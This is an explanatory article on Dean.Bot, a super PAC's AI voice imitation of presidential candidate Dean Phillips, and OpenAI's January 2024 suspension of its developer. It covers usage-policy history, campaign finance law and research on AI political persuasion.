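# Dean.Bot and OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots

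## What was Dean.Bot?

Dean.Bot was a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman from Minnesota who challenged President Joe Biden for their party's 2024 presidential nomination. Visitors to the website Dean.Bot could ask it questions and hear answers in a synthetic copy of Phillips's voice. Delphi, a start-up that makes AI copies of real people, built it for We Deserve Better, a political group supporting Phillips, and ran it partly on the technology behind ChatGPT. The bot went online in mid-January 2024 and stayed up for a few days until OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suspended Delphi's account for breaking its rules. According to Spectrum News, this was the first known case of OpenAI restricting the use of AI in a political campaign.

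### The candidate and the New Hampshire primary

Phillips had sat in the House of Representatives since 2019 and had earlier run his family's liquor company. He entered the race in October 2023. His main argument, which Gizmodo's *Who Is Dean Phillips* relayed without much sympathy, was that Biden, at 81, was too old and would lose to Donald Trump. Phillips was 55. Few voters knew who he was, and *AI has entered the race to primary Joe Biden* (Moran, 2024) put his support at 7% in the polls.

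American parties choose their presidential nominees through a series of state votes, mostly primaries, and New Hampshire traditionally holds the first. In 2024 it voted on 23 January. The national Democratic Party wanted South Carolina to go first and had declared the New Hampshire result meaningless, so Biden stayed off the ballot and his supporters had to write in his name. This gave a challenger who was on the ballot about as good a chance as any state would. Phillips took 20% of the vote, according to Cuenco (2024) in the magazine UnHerd. Fortune (2024) reported that Biden won by a wide margin as a write-in candidate. Phillips left the race on 6 March.

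Nothing in Phillips's record in Congress suggested a special interest in AI. But during the campaign he promised to be "the first AI president in American history", warned against regulating the technology too eagerly, and described Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a friend and a source of advice. Cuenco attributes the change to Phillips's need for rich patrons, since he had no national following. Gizmodo leaned toward the same explanation but allowed that he might simply have been excited about AI.

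### The people and the money

We Deserve Better was a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on an election but may not coordinate its spending with the candidate it supports. An ordinary political committee may take no more than $5,000 a year from any one donor, and nothing from companies. Campaign Legal Center (2024), a watchdog group, explained in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, that a super PAC is exempt from both limits only while it acts independently. Any money it spends by arrangement with the candidate counts as a contribution to that candidate. This put Dean.Bot in an odd position, because it talked as if it were Phillips on behalf of people who were legally barred from planning their spending with him.

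Two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, started the group. Krisiloff was an early OpenAI employee and a former chief of staff to Altman. By then he ran Conception, a company trying to turn stem cells into human eggs. He told reporters that the Democrats should hold open primaries and debates, and that people had noticed Biden slowing down.

In October 2023 Krisiloff and his brother Scott also volunteered for the Phillips campaign and spoke with the candidate and his senior staff. They stopped in November, and on 1 December Matt Krisiloff registered the super PAC, with Scott as a director. The brothers gave these dates in sworn statements that the group's lawyer, McCoy (2024), sent to the Federal Election Commission. In a dispute over television advertising rather than the chatbot, Campaign Legal Center alleged illegal coordination. It considered the gap between the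 brothers' leaving the campaign and the registration suspiciously short, and pointed out that "We Deserve Better" had been on a list of slogans the campaign was thinking of testing. The brothers denied using any inside information. The Federal Election Commission (2025) dismissed the allegations for insufficient evidence and closed the file in May 2025.

Press accounts of the group's finances seem to conflict, mostly because some report money raised and others money spent. Political Wire's *Silicon Valley Makes Its Anti-Biden Move* (2023) relayed a December 2023 report by the news site Puck that tech insiders had put up half a million dollars to launch the group. By late January the group had raised at least $4 million. Campaign Legal Center, drawing on the Washington Post, noted that just 17 donors had provided all the launch money.

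The best-known donor was Bill Ackman, a billionaire hedge fund manager, who gave $1 million. The Tribune reported that he called it by far the largest sum he had ever put behind a candidate. Altman declined to contribute, according to The New Republic's *The A.I. Bot Version of Dean Phillips Is Way Better*. According to the Federal Election Commission's (2025) table of super PACs, We Deserve Better had taken in $5,230,657 and spent $5,060,770 by the end of September 2024, so Ackman's gift was almost a fifth of its income.

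Its direct spending in support of Phillips was much smaller, at $2,905,066 by the Commission's later count. Campaign Legal Center had calculated more than $3.3 million from the group's early filings, but many of those entries were estimates, and some may have counted the same purchase twice. For example, in the itemised list in ProPublica's *We Deserve Better, Inc. Independent Expenditures* (2024), a broadcast purchase of $365,421 under Massachusetts on 17 January exactly equals the sum of two purchases under New Hampshire on the same day. Most of the items are television, Google and Meta advertising for the New Hampshire vote. The January entries include no payment to Delphi, so they don't show what the bot cost.

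### How the bot worked

Dean.Bot wrote its answers with a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and writes new answers to the questions it receives. In early 2024 OpenAI kept its models on its own computers and sold access to them through an API, a connection that lets outside developers use a company's model in their own products. The developer's software sends the user's question to OpenAI over the internet, along with any instructions and background material the developer wants the model to have. The model writes a reply, and the developer's software passes it on to the user.

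The person asking doesn't need an OpenAI account and may not know which company's model is answering. The developer has to follow OpenAI's usage policies, the company's published rules on what its models may do and for whom. If OpenAI closes the developer's account, requests from that account no longer get replies.

Some reports, including Voicebot's *OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules* (2024), placed Dean.Bot in the GPT Store, OpenAI's catalogue of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure and that run inside ChatGPT itself. This is probably a mistake. OpenAI told Spectrum News in a statement that it had removed a "developer account" for breaking its "API usage policies", and did not mention the store. Spectrum News also described conversations at the bot's own web address, and Voicebot itself described the bot answering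 voters on a website, as a product that used the API would.

Delphi used recordings of Phillips's speeches and interviews to make the imitation. These supplied both the opinions and the voice, and the website told visitors that the bot sounded like the congressman and drew on his ideas. OpenAI's model was only one part of the product, and a developer can replace such a model with another company's, or an open-source one, and keep the rest.

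In *Prepare yourself. A Donald Trump chatbot is about to be unleashed* (Schreckinger, 2023), Delphi co-founder Dara Ladjevardian said that the company's earlier candidate bots used different models to interpret a question, provide context for it, and reason towards an answer. The models came from OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic, and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Dean.Bot came from the same firm four months later and probably followed a similar design.

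Before talking to the bot, visitors had to confirm that they had read a notice describing it as "an AI voice bot" of Phillips and a "fun educational tool". The notice warned that the bot might say things that were wrong or that it should not say, and that its answers should be taken "with a grain of salt". Visitors could then ask about anything. In a voice bot of this kind, software first turns the spoken question into text. A language model then writes a reply using material about the candidate, and a voice generator trained on recordings of the candidate reads it aloud. These steps have to finish within moments for the exchange to feel like a phone call.

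When The New Republic's writer asked the bot about deep-fried Twinkies, a snack that candidates eat at state fairs, it replied, "Sharing meals is a fundamental human experience that brings people together." The answer is bland, but it shows that the model could produce something a friendly politician might plausibly say, whether or not Phillips had ever discussed the subject. When the writer told the bot, twice, that it was better than the real Phillips, its reply included a reminder that it was not the actual man. At least in that conversation, the disclosure was not limited to the opening notice.

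On the bot's website, We Deserve Better imagined that within five years anyone might be able to speak to an AI version of the president at any time, and that the president would learn from the combined feedback from all those conversations. The group also hoped the bot would start a discussion about how to regulate such tools.

### Earlier candidate chatbots

Moran wrote that the 2024 race had seen nothing like a candidate stand-in before Dean.Bot. In fact there had been several.

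In the summer of 2023, a super PAC supporting Francis Suarez, the mayor of Miami and briefly a Republican presidential candidate, released "AI Francis Suarez", an animated likeness that answered questions on video. The Associated Press reported that the program listened to a question and matched it to one of a set of video answers, using a commercial product called VideoAsk. Futurism found that all the answers were pre-recorded and often matched the questions poorly. When asked about healthcare or the war in Ukraine, the bot played an unrelated speech about Biden's failures, the police and China. This design lets campaign staff approve every sentence in advance, but the bot has no relevant answer on subjects that nobody thought to record.

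Asa Hutchinson, a former governor of Arkansas, was another Republican candidate with a chatbot. He had failed to qualify for the second Republican debate, on 27 September 2023, and that afternoon his campaign put a chatbot online so that voters could question it instead. The bot's replies were almost certainly new text from a language model, although the Hutchinson Campaign's *Governor Hutchinson Unveils Interactive AI Interface* (2023) described it as "programmed to respond" with the governor's positions, which could suggest fixed answers. Huggins reported in *‘Eggs do not melt’* that people promptly asked the bot how babies are made and whether it would go on the podcast of Andrew Tate, a notorious online personality, and posted its answers. No campaign writes scripts for such questions. By the time TechTarget wrote about the bot, Hutchinson had quit the race and it no longer worked.

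Delphi's own Chat2024, launched in September 2023, was the most ambitious of the earlier attempts. The website had chatbots of 17 presidential candidates, including Biden, Trump, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and the academic Cornel West, then running as a Green. Delphi had gathered at least a hundred sources for each candidate, including writings and video appearances. Visitors could question one bot, put the same question to all 17, or have two debate each other. The site could read replies aloud in an imitation of the candidate's voice, and in one-to-one chats it listed the sources for each answer, mostly YouTube videos.

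Schreckinger, who tested the site for Politico, thought the imitations were pretty good. The West bot opened one reply with "My dear interlocutor", and pairs of bots could debate topics that the user chose, though they tended to repeat the same talking points until someone asked a new question. His account seems to contradict Cuenco's claim that Delphi's previous political voice bots could deliver only pre-written answers, and that Dean.Bot was the first candidate bot capable of free conversation. Schreckinger had used the earlier bots, and a company can't script a debate between any two of 17 candidates on whatever topic a user chooses. Dean.Bot differed from Chat2024, a demonstration covering the whole field, because its sponsor was a group spending millions to get one of the candidates elected.

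Ladjevardian had been looking for political customers. In 2020 he knocked on doors around Houston for his mother, Sima Ladjevardian, who was running for Congress and lost. He came away believing that most voters knew candidates only from snippets of television, and that a chatbot would let them learn more. He hoped to use Chat2024 to attract campaigns at every level and persuade them to pay for bots on their own websites. He also thought Delphi could offer to analyse the questions voters typed and tell campaigns what the public cared about. Dean.Bot came close to what he had described to Schreckinger, except that the customer was a super PAC. Delphi's political work did not last, but the company stayed in business. On a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Delphi’s Dara Ladjevardian*, he introduced his hosts to an AI Arnold Schwarzenegger that gives fitness advice.

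## Why did OpenAI suspend the developer?

OpenAI suspended Delphi because it judged that Dean.Bot broke two rules, which ban using its models for political campaigning and imitating a person without consent. A spokesperson cited both rules in a statement to reporters on Monday 22 January 2024 and said the developer had been "knowingly violating" them, as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI bans developer of Dean Phillips bot, its first known political restriction*. Delphi said it had misread the terms. Given the history of the rules, that is hard to believe about the campaigning ban, though somewhat more plausible for the impersonation rule.

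### The rules before Dean.Bot

OpenAI had prohibited campaign use in some form since at least the autumn of 2022, although *OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules* called the rules "recently codified". *A Campaign Aide Didn't Write That Email. A.I. Did* (Goldmacher, 2023), a New York Times article, quoted a list of forbidden uses from autumn 2022 that put "political campaigns" next to adult content, spam and hateful content. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), dated 15 February, also listed "Political campaigning or lobbying" as a disallowed use, with no explanation or exceptions.

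The blanket ban lasted only a few more weeks. When the Times asked how campaigns could use OpenAI's tools, Kim Malfacini, who had helped write the rules, said that campaigns were free to use the tools for campaigning and that the company was trying to stop "scaled use". OpenAI then revised the text, and Goldmacher reported that it now prohibited "generating high volumes of campaign materials". Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* listed other uses that the March 2023 text prohibited, including targeting particular demographic groups with campaign material and building campaign chatbots. The text made an exception for "grassroots advocacy campaigns".

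The revision therefore relaxed the ban for a campaign worker who wanted help with one email, but made it more explicit for anyone planning a product like Dean.Bot. OpenAI's rules had explicitly banned campaign chatbots for about ten months when the bot went online. Reporters who thought the rule was new may have had reason to, since the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists changes in February 2023 and January 2024 but none in between.

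The 2023 rules confused some people who tried to follow them. In *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked what "scaled use" meant and whether it would cover a firm that writes fundraising emails for dozens of campaigns. The user added that a separate OpenAI policy, on publishing AI-written material, still seemed to rule out campaign content altogether. These were fair questions, but they concerned emails and the firms that write them, and a chatbot that campaigns for a candidate was a much clearer case.

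The impersonation rule had changed more. Under the February 2023 policies, a product that simulated a living person needed either that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". Dean.Bot's opening notice might well have satisfied this. A label was apparently no longer enough by January 2024, since OpenAI's statement that month mentioned only consent, as did the summary of the rule in *Silicon Valley insiders are trying to unseat Biden with help from AI*, The Washington Post's first story on the bot.

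OpenAI reissued its policies on 10 January 2024, days before the launch. In its list of changes, OpenAI described the revision as an attempt to be clearer and give more guidance for each service. Bai (2024) came to much the same view in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, written for a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. Bai found that OpenAI had sorted its prohibitions into three lists, and that the list that applied to everyone consisted of existing restrictions, reworded and with examples added.

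The new wording on politics prohibited "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying" and gave one example, campaign materials tailored to specific demographics. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal paper, quotes the clause. It does not mention chatbots, so a developer who first read the policy in January would have missed the most direct warning in the older text. Still, a super PAC's imitation of its candidate, released just before a primary, is hard to see as anything but political campaigning.

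Five days later, on 15 January, OpenAI (2024) published a post about its plans for that year's elections. This time it listed "chatbots impersonating candidates" among the abuses it was working to prevent, alongside deepfakes and large-scale influence operations. OpenAI said it would not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more about how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion", meaning arguments adapted to the individual reader or listener. It said it prohibited impersonation because people want to know whether they are dealing with a real person, business or government.

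The first reason, the ban on campaign applications, is provisional, since OpenAI could in principle lift it if evidence showed that chatbots persuade people poorly. The ban also applies regardless of consent. If Phillips had signed a form allowing Delphi to copy his voice and opinions, the bot would have satisfied the impersonation rule but would still have been a campaign application.

### From launch to suspension

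We Deserve Better put Dean.Bot online in the same week as OpenAI's election post. OpenAI did not have to approve it first. The company had once reviewed developers' applications, but according to its list of changes, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022. The following month it stopped requiring them to register their applications. From then on it relied on automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

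By Thursday 18 January, The Washington Post had asked the super PAC how the bot fitted with OpenAI's rules. Krisiloff told the paper he had responded by asking Delphi to remove ChatGPT from Dean.Bot and rely on open-source models, some of which the product already used. The Post reported that Delphi agreed. OpenAI said it was looking into the issue.

The Hill dates the Post's story to Friday 19 January. Late that day OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, and Delphi took the bot down. The Post reported the suspension on Saturday. On Sunday Delphi posted an apology to OpenAI and We Deserve Better, and said it had changed its terms to bar political organisations and individuals from its platform. Ladjevardian, the Delphi co-founder, had also refunded the super PAC, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*, which relayed the Post's reporting.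 On Monday, the day before the primary, visitors to the website found a message about technical difficulties and the line "DeanBot is away campaigning right now!"

That Monday the New Hampshire Attorney General's office also said it was investigating robocalls that apparently imitated Biden's voice and urged people not to vote. News outlets often reported the two stories together, but the news of the robocalls came after the suspension, so it can't have been the reason for it.

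The bot that Delphi took down on Friday night had reportedly stopped using ChatGPT. Spectrum News, again drawing on the Post, reported that a new version built on open-source technology stayed up until Delphi disabled it in response to the suspension. IBTimes UK suggested that the switch came after the suspension and that the bot was still available, but it also said that Delphi had removed the bot. Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips* also reports that Delphi removed the bot after OpenAI suspended the account.

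If the switch was complete, closing the account could not have stopped Dean.Bot. Delphi must then have chosen to take the bot down, probably to get its account back for its other products.

But the evidence for the switch is thin. It comes from Krisiloff, who was the customer, not the engineer, and had an interest in showing that his group had acted promptly. The Hill reported only that he had asked for the change. Adapting software to a different model can take time, and a voice bot with several parts might have kept sending some requests to OpenAI after its main model had changed.

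### Did Delphi know?

Delphi said in its post that it had wrongly believed OpenAI's terms allowed a political action committee supporting Phillips to "create a clone of him using our platform". IBTimes UK quoted Ladjevardian as telling the Post that the company had not understood that such a group "may not and did not coordinate with or seek permission from" the candidate it supports. Delphi seems to have assumed that We Deserve Better, which was raising millions for Phillips, had his approval.

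People unfamiliar with American campaign finance do make this mistake. Most would expect a candidate's wealthiest supporters to be in touch with him, and the law restricting coordination between super PACs and campaigns is fairly strange. But Ladjevardian had spent months looking for political customers, so he was not entirely an outsider.

The larger weakness is that the explanation covers only the impersonation rule. A misunderstanding about Phillips's permission could lead a developer to think it had consent to copy him, but not that the product wasn't campaigning. About campaigning, Delphi said only in general terms that it had thought the arrangement was acceptable, although OpenAI's published rules had prohibited campaign chatbots since the previous March.

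Delphi could have made a better argument by pointing to its Chat2024 site, which had been imitating candidates for months, partly with OpenAI's models. If Dean.Bot really was the first political use that OpenAI acted against, OpenAI had let Chat2024 run, and Delphi might reasonably have taken this for tolerance. But that tolerance would not obviously extend to a bot made for one candidate's backers.

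OpenAI never explained what it meant by "knowingly". It may have warned Delphi earlier, without result. It may have meant that anyone who accepts published rules knows what they say, which would make nearly every violation a knowing one. Or it may have meant the last two days, if Delphi was still sending some requests to OpenAI's models then, because by that point the Post's questions had certainly made Delphi aware of the rules. Neither company has published its correspondence, and the news reports don't mention a warning.

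A warning would have been consistent with OpenAI's practice elsewhere. Under its February 2023 policies, the company might first ask a developer to make changes, then suspend or terminate the account for "repeated or serious violations". *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) reproduces a notice that OpenAI sent to the paper's researchers when they used its model to generate speeches. It instructed their organisation to stop the prohibited use immediately, but did not mention closing the account. If Delphi received no such notice, OpenAI treated it more harshly than it treated the researchers, perhaps because Delphi's bot was already talking to voters a few days before an election.

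Phillips's position also remains unclear. That Thursday, he told an AI event in New Hampshire that he favoured campaigns and PACs using the technology, within limits, and that good examples would help people stop fearing it. Supporting such use does not mean he agreed to be copied. His campaign did not respond to Spectrum News's request for comment.

### Was this the first enforcement?

The Post reported that OpenAI had never done this before, and other outlets repeated the claim with small differences. The Hill called it the first known restriction on a "political campaign or committee", which is about as much as the evidence supports. OpenAI had already applied its political rules to at least one other company.

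In May 2023 Semafor reported on a press release from FiscalNote, a Washington firm that sells data and software to lobbyists. In it, FiscalNote said it would use ChatGPT to raise productivity in the "multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry". OpenAI told the company that it couldn't advertise ChatGPT for politics. FiscalNote removed the passage, and the release then had an editor's note limiting the use of ChatGPT to "grassroots advocacy campaigns". The company said it had made the cut for clarity and had never intended to break the rules.

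The problem was how FiscalNote had described two connected products. VoterVoice helps interest groups send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. SmartCheck used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on things like email subject lines, and OpenAI did not object to it. OpenAI's intervention led to a change in a press release but, as far as anyone reported, not in the product. The case concerned lobbying, not an election, and FiscalNote kept its access, so Dean.Bot can still count as the first known case of OpenAI cutting off a developer over an election campaign.

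Ordinary ChatGPT users saw little sign of enforcement. In August 2023 the Post asked the chatbot for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump, and for a case that would persuade a city dweller in their twenties to vote for Biden. Engadget reported that it produced both at once. The Trump message promised economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for the reader's family, and the Biden message listed his administration's policies that benefit young people in cities. The March rules had prohibited messages for chosen demographic groups.

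Malfacini told the Post that OpenAI regarded politics as an area of heightened risk and didn't want to "wade into those waters". She said a filter was hard to build because a system that blocks campaign messages can easily block a public health campaign or a small business's marketing copy too. OpenAI had told Semafor that it was developing a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to flag requests for large volumes of material related to elections or lobbying.

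Such a classifier would probably have had trouble with Dean.Bot. The bot gave short replies to one person at a time, and a question about healthcare to a bot imitating a congressman looks much like any other conversation. A reviewer who read the developer's instructions to the model would have understood the bot's purpose immediately, but someone first had to decide to review that account.

Reporters seem to have prompted OpenAI to look into Dean.Bot. Spectrum News, citing the Post, wrote that OpenAI suspended the developer in response to the newspaper's article. OpenAI has not said whether it had noticed the bot before the Post contacted it, and its remark that it was "looking into the issue" fits either possibility. The earlier episodes were similar. OpenAI rewrote its rules in March 2023 after the Times contacted it, and it corrected FiscalNote after a press release publicized the problem.

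This pattern may partly reflect how such cases become public. Journalists write about the violations they discover, and a developer who loses an account quietly has little reason to announce it. Semafor noted in 2023 that OpenAI, unlike most large social media platforms, did not publish regular reports on how often it caught people breaking its rules. OpenAI could have closed other campaign accounts before Delphi's without the public hearing of it.

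Leaving Dean.Bot alone would also have been unusually awkward for OpenAI. The company had promised that same week to keep candidate chatbots off its platform, and once the Post had reported Krisiloff's and Phillips's ties to Altman alongside the ban, inaction would have looked like a favour.

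## Should a candidate chatbot that says it is AI be banned?

Dean.Bot told its visitors that it was an AI, but neither of the rules OpenAI cited made an exception for bots that do so. People at the time argued mostly about deception and whether the bot represented Phillips accurately. The research on persuasion and the legal arguments about free speech mostly came later and concerned other uses of AI, so they apply less directly to Dean.Bot.

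### Deception

When the bot launched, Paul Barrett, deputy director of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, told The Washington Post that a disclaimer was not enough. He called the bot a "Pandora's box problem" and worried less about its own visitors than about what would follow. He thought that once voters were used to chatting with AI versions of candidates, opponents would soon make bots that put false words in a politician's mouth, and eventually nobody would believe anything.

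The makers hoped the bot would make Phillips accessible to more voters. Every visitor had accepted the opening notice, and the Post compared the conversations to "a somewhat stilted phone chat". The makers have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether visitors were deceived.

Another weakness of a label is that it stays on the website. Anyone could have recorded the bot saying something foolish in Phillips's voice and posted the clip without the notice. But a person who wants a fake clip doesn't need a candidate chatbot. Voice-cloning software will read aloud any script the user types, which is easier than getting a bot to say the right sentence.

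Steve Kramer, a political consultant, showed how easy this was on the weekend after OpenAI suspended Delphi. He had paid a magician $150 to make a recording that sounded like Biden's voice, and thousands of New Hampshire voters received it in a phone call two days before the primary. According to the League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, the recording told them, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. The call did not disclose that the voice was synthetic, and it displayed the phone number of a prominent local Democrat.

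Kramer had also worked for Phillips's campaign, which denied any involvement in the calls, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Prosecutors charged him with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls but said he had meant them as a warning about AI. He also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll that the national party had disowned. A jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025.

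Regulators and private plaintiffs had more success in winning penalties. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone network, fined Kramer $6 million under a law against faking caller ID (*Forfeiture Order*, 2024). Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The League and three voters also sued, and on 21 November 2025 a federal court ordered Kramer to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from repeating the conduct nationwide. Kramer told reporters that he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

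The League of Women Voters called the judgment a "critical precedent". That seems generous, because Kramer never appeared in court and the judge ruled against him by default, with no one arguing his side.

The robocall weakens Barrett's prediction that labelled bots would lead to deceptive ones. Kramer needed only 36 hours to make and send his fake, and nothing suggests that he got the idea from Dean.Bot. Banning labelled bots would not have stopped him. Barrett's point about cynicism is harder to dismiss. If no legitimate campaign uses a synthetic copy of a candidate's voice, voters can learn to treat any such copy as a fraud. Labelled bots make that rule less reliable, which does some harm, though nobody knows how much.

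### Accuracy

A visitor can know that a bot is an AI and still misunderstand the candidate's views. The New Republic's writer tested Dean.Bot on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes just after Phillips's campaign had removed the phrase from its platform. The campaign made the change at about the time that Ackman, a prominent critic of such programmes, gave the super PAC his $1 million. Phillips denied that any donor had influenced him.

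The writer asked the bot whether DEI did more harm than good, and preferred its answer to the real Phillips's. The bot called DEI efforts "essential" and said that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks "when done right". When The New York Times asked Phillips much the same question, he said that he supported diversity, equity and inclusion, adding "Period" after each, and then complained that the media were interested only in slogans.

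The exchange is a problem because a voter heard a plain commitment that Phillips was avoiding at the time. The bot may have relied on older speeches, or the language model may have given the answer it would give on anyone's behalf. However, his spokesperson had told Politico that only the wording had changed and the policy was the same. If so, the bot described his policy correctly and only missed that week's change of message.

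The Kennedy bot on Delphi's earlier Chat2024 site made a clearer mistake by reversing his position on one of his main issues. In a debate about social media, it defended platforms' right to refuse to publish anything they chose. Schreckinger pointed out that three months before the debate, Kennedy had told a House hearing that Congress should prohibit censorship by platforms.

Schreckinger added that real politicians contradict themselves too, and The New Republic's writer joked that Dean.Bot's disclaimer would suit any of them. But a politician who misspeaks can correct the statement and takes the blame for it. We Deserve Better would have been responsible for Dean.Bot's errors, even though the bot spoke in Phillips's voice. Two exchanges picked out by journalists are weak evidence of how often such bots are wrong, but they do show that a visitor can't tell from an "AI" label which answers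 the candidate would stand by.

### Could the super PAC have asked for permission?

The candidate's consent would help with this, since a campaign that has approved a bot can check its answers and has a reason to fix them. But a super PAC must stay independent of the candidate. According to *OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules*, either We Deserve Better had copied Phillips without permission, which OpenAI prohibited, or it had his permission and he might have broken campaign finance law.

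According to *Coordinated communications*, a Federal Election Commission guide, a message counts as coordinated only if it passes tests on payment, conduct and content.

The bot meets the payment test because someone other than the campaign paid for it. The conduct test concerns how the payer and the candidate dealt with each other. It can be met without a formal agreement if the payer suggests a message and the candidate assents. If We Deserve Better had asked Phillips whether it could launch a talking copy of him, and he had said yes, that would almost certainly have met the test.

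The exceptions would not have helped much. A candidate may answer a group's questions about policy, and a group may draw on public speeches and interviews, as Delphi did. But the exception for public material does not apply when the candidate agrees to a suggestion from the payer.

The super PAC would have had a better argument on content. Most of the content standards apply only to a "public communication". According to an FEC summary of the internet rules, that term excludes what people put on their own websites but includes what they pay to place on someone else's. Dean.Bot had its own web address, so consent might not have made it a coordinated communication, although paid advertisements for it could still have counted.

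The fee to Delphi raises a further difficulty because, under the FEC's *Subpart C—Coordination* (2024), spending arranged with a candidate can count as a contribution even when it does not pay for a coordinated communication. In July 2024, six months after Dean.Bot, a federal appeals court considered how this rule fits with the internet exception. The case involved Correct the Record, a group that had openly worked with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and treated its spending as the cost of producing free online posts.

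In *Campaign Legal Center v. FEC*, Pillard (2024) wrote for the court that a free post on a group's own site is not a contribution, even when the group coordinates it with the campaign. But the exception did not cover every expense linked to a post. For example, a group could not avoid the rules on a poll it had commissioned by publishing the results on a blog. The watchdog that brought the case apparently accepted that the cost of producing an online video was exempt. A fee for building a talking website looks closer to the video than to the poll, but the court left the Commission to decide exactly which expenses are exempt.

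Asking for Phillips's consent might have been legal, but the super PAC could not have been sure in January 2024, and a cautious lawyer would have advised against asking. The group later relied on not having asked. In a March 2024 letter released by the Federal Election Commission, its lawyer wrote that campaign representatives had "never requested, suggested, or assented to" any of the group's communications. If that statement covers Dean.Bot, Phillips had not consented to the bot. The Commission never ruled on it.

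On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on how much parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* (2026), a law firm's note, says that the restrictions on super PACs remain. A party can now consult its candidate and pay for a bot much more freely than a super PAC can. For now, a super PAC that broke the rules would run little risk of a penalty. CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that the Commission was down to two members in October 2026 and could not enforce the law.

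OpenAI's impersonation rule thus restricts independent supporters much more than a candidate's own campaign. That seems reasonable, because voters are better off when Phillips has to answer for a bot that speaks as him. We Deserve Better could have built a bot that argued for Phillips in its own name and voice, which needs nobody's permission. OpenAI's campaigning ban would have prohibited that bot too, and neither consent nor accuracy fully explains why.

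### Persuasion

The campaigning ban rested on a different worry, OpenAI's uncertainty about how well its models persuade people. Researchers have since learned a good deal.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, almost 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. A conversation shifted opinions about 40% to 50% more than a short written message did, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade made a much larger difference, increasing its effect by up to 51%.

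The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims. But the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A campaign that tuned its bot to win votes could make it misinform people more often, even without intending to.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a bot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Likely Trump voters who talked with the Harris bot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Likely Harris voters who talked with the Trump bot moved about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for television advertisements.

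In both studies the participants knew that they were talking to an AI, so a notice like Dean.Bot's may prevent deception and still leave the bot persuasive. But campaigns are supposed to persuade people who know what they are listening to. The objection to a labelled bot is much stronger if the bot persuades with false claims.

Other experiments disagree about whether tailoring a message to the reader makes it more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that personal details helped. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive.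 Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants than a typical study of this kind and could detect small differences, so their result probably deserves the most weight.

The models have also improved since Dean.Bot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than even skilled human persuaders.

But the conditions in these experiments were very different from those on a candidate's website. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a company that supplies people for online studies, and their participants had agreed to hold a conversation. Dean.Bot's visitors had to hear about it, go to the site, accept a notice and think of something to ask. Many were probably journalists, supporters or people hoping to make it say something silly. Committed opponents like those in Lin's experiments would seldom have visited. Dean.Bot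 also spoke aloud, whereas the experiments used text. No published account says that its makers had instructed it to change anyone's mind.

The experiments could also understate the effect on the site's visitors. Most New Hampshire Democrats knew little about Phillips, and primary voters can't choose by party, so opinions of him were probably easier to change than opinions of Trump. But a four-point shift on a preference scale does not mean that 4% of people change their vote. Phillips lost by a wide margin, and a website that was up for a few days could hardly have affected the result.

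OpenAI's caution was reasonable in January 2024, when the company had much less evidence. Later evidence somewhat supports that caution, although OpenAI had singled out "personalized persuasion", and tailoring messages to individuals now looks less important than the conversation itself. The risk is also much greater when a campaign sends a bot to millions of people, for instance by text message, than when it puts one on a website.

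### Free speech

If a government had banned Dean.Bot, We Deserve Better would have had a strong case in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how governments may restrict speech, and it protects campaign speech especially strongly. In its June 2026 decision on party spending, the Supreme Court repeated that this protection has its "fullest and most urgent application" in campaigns for office, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports.

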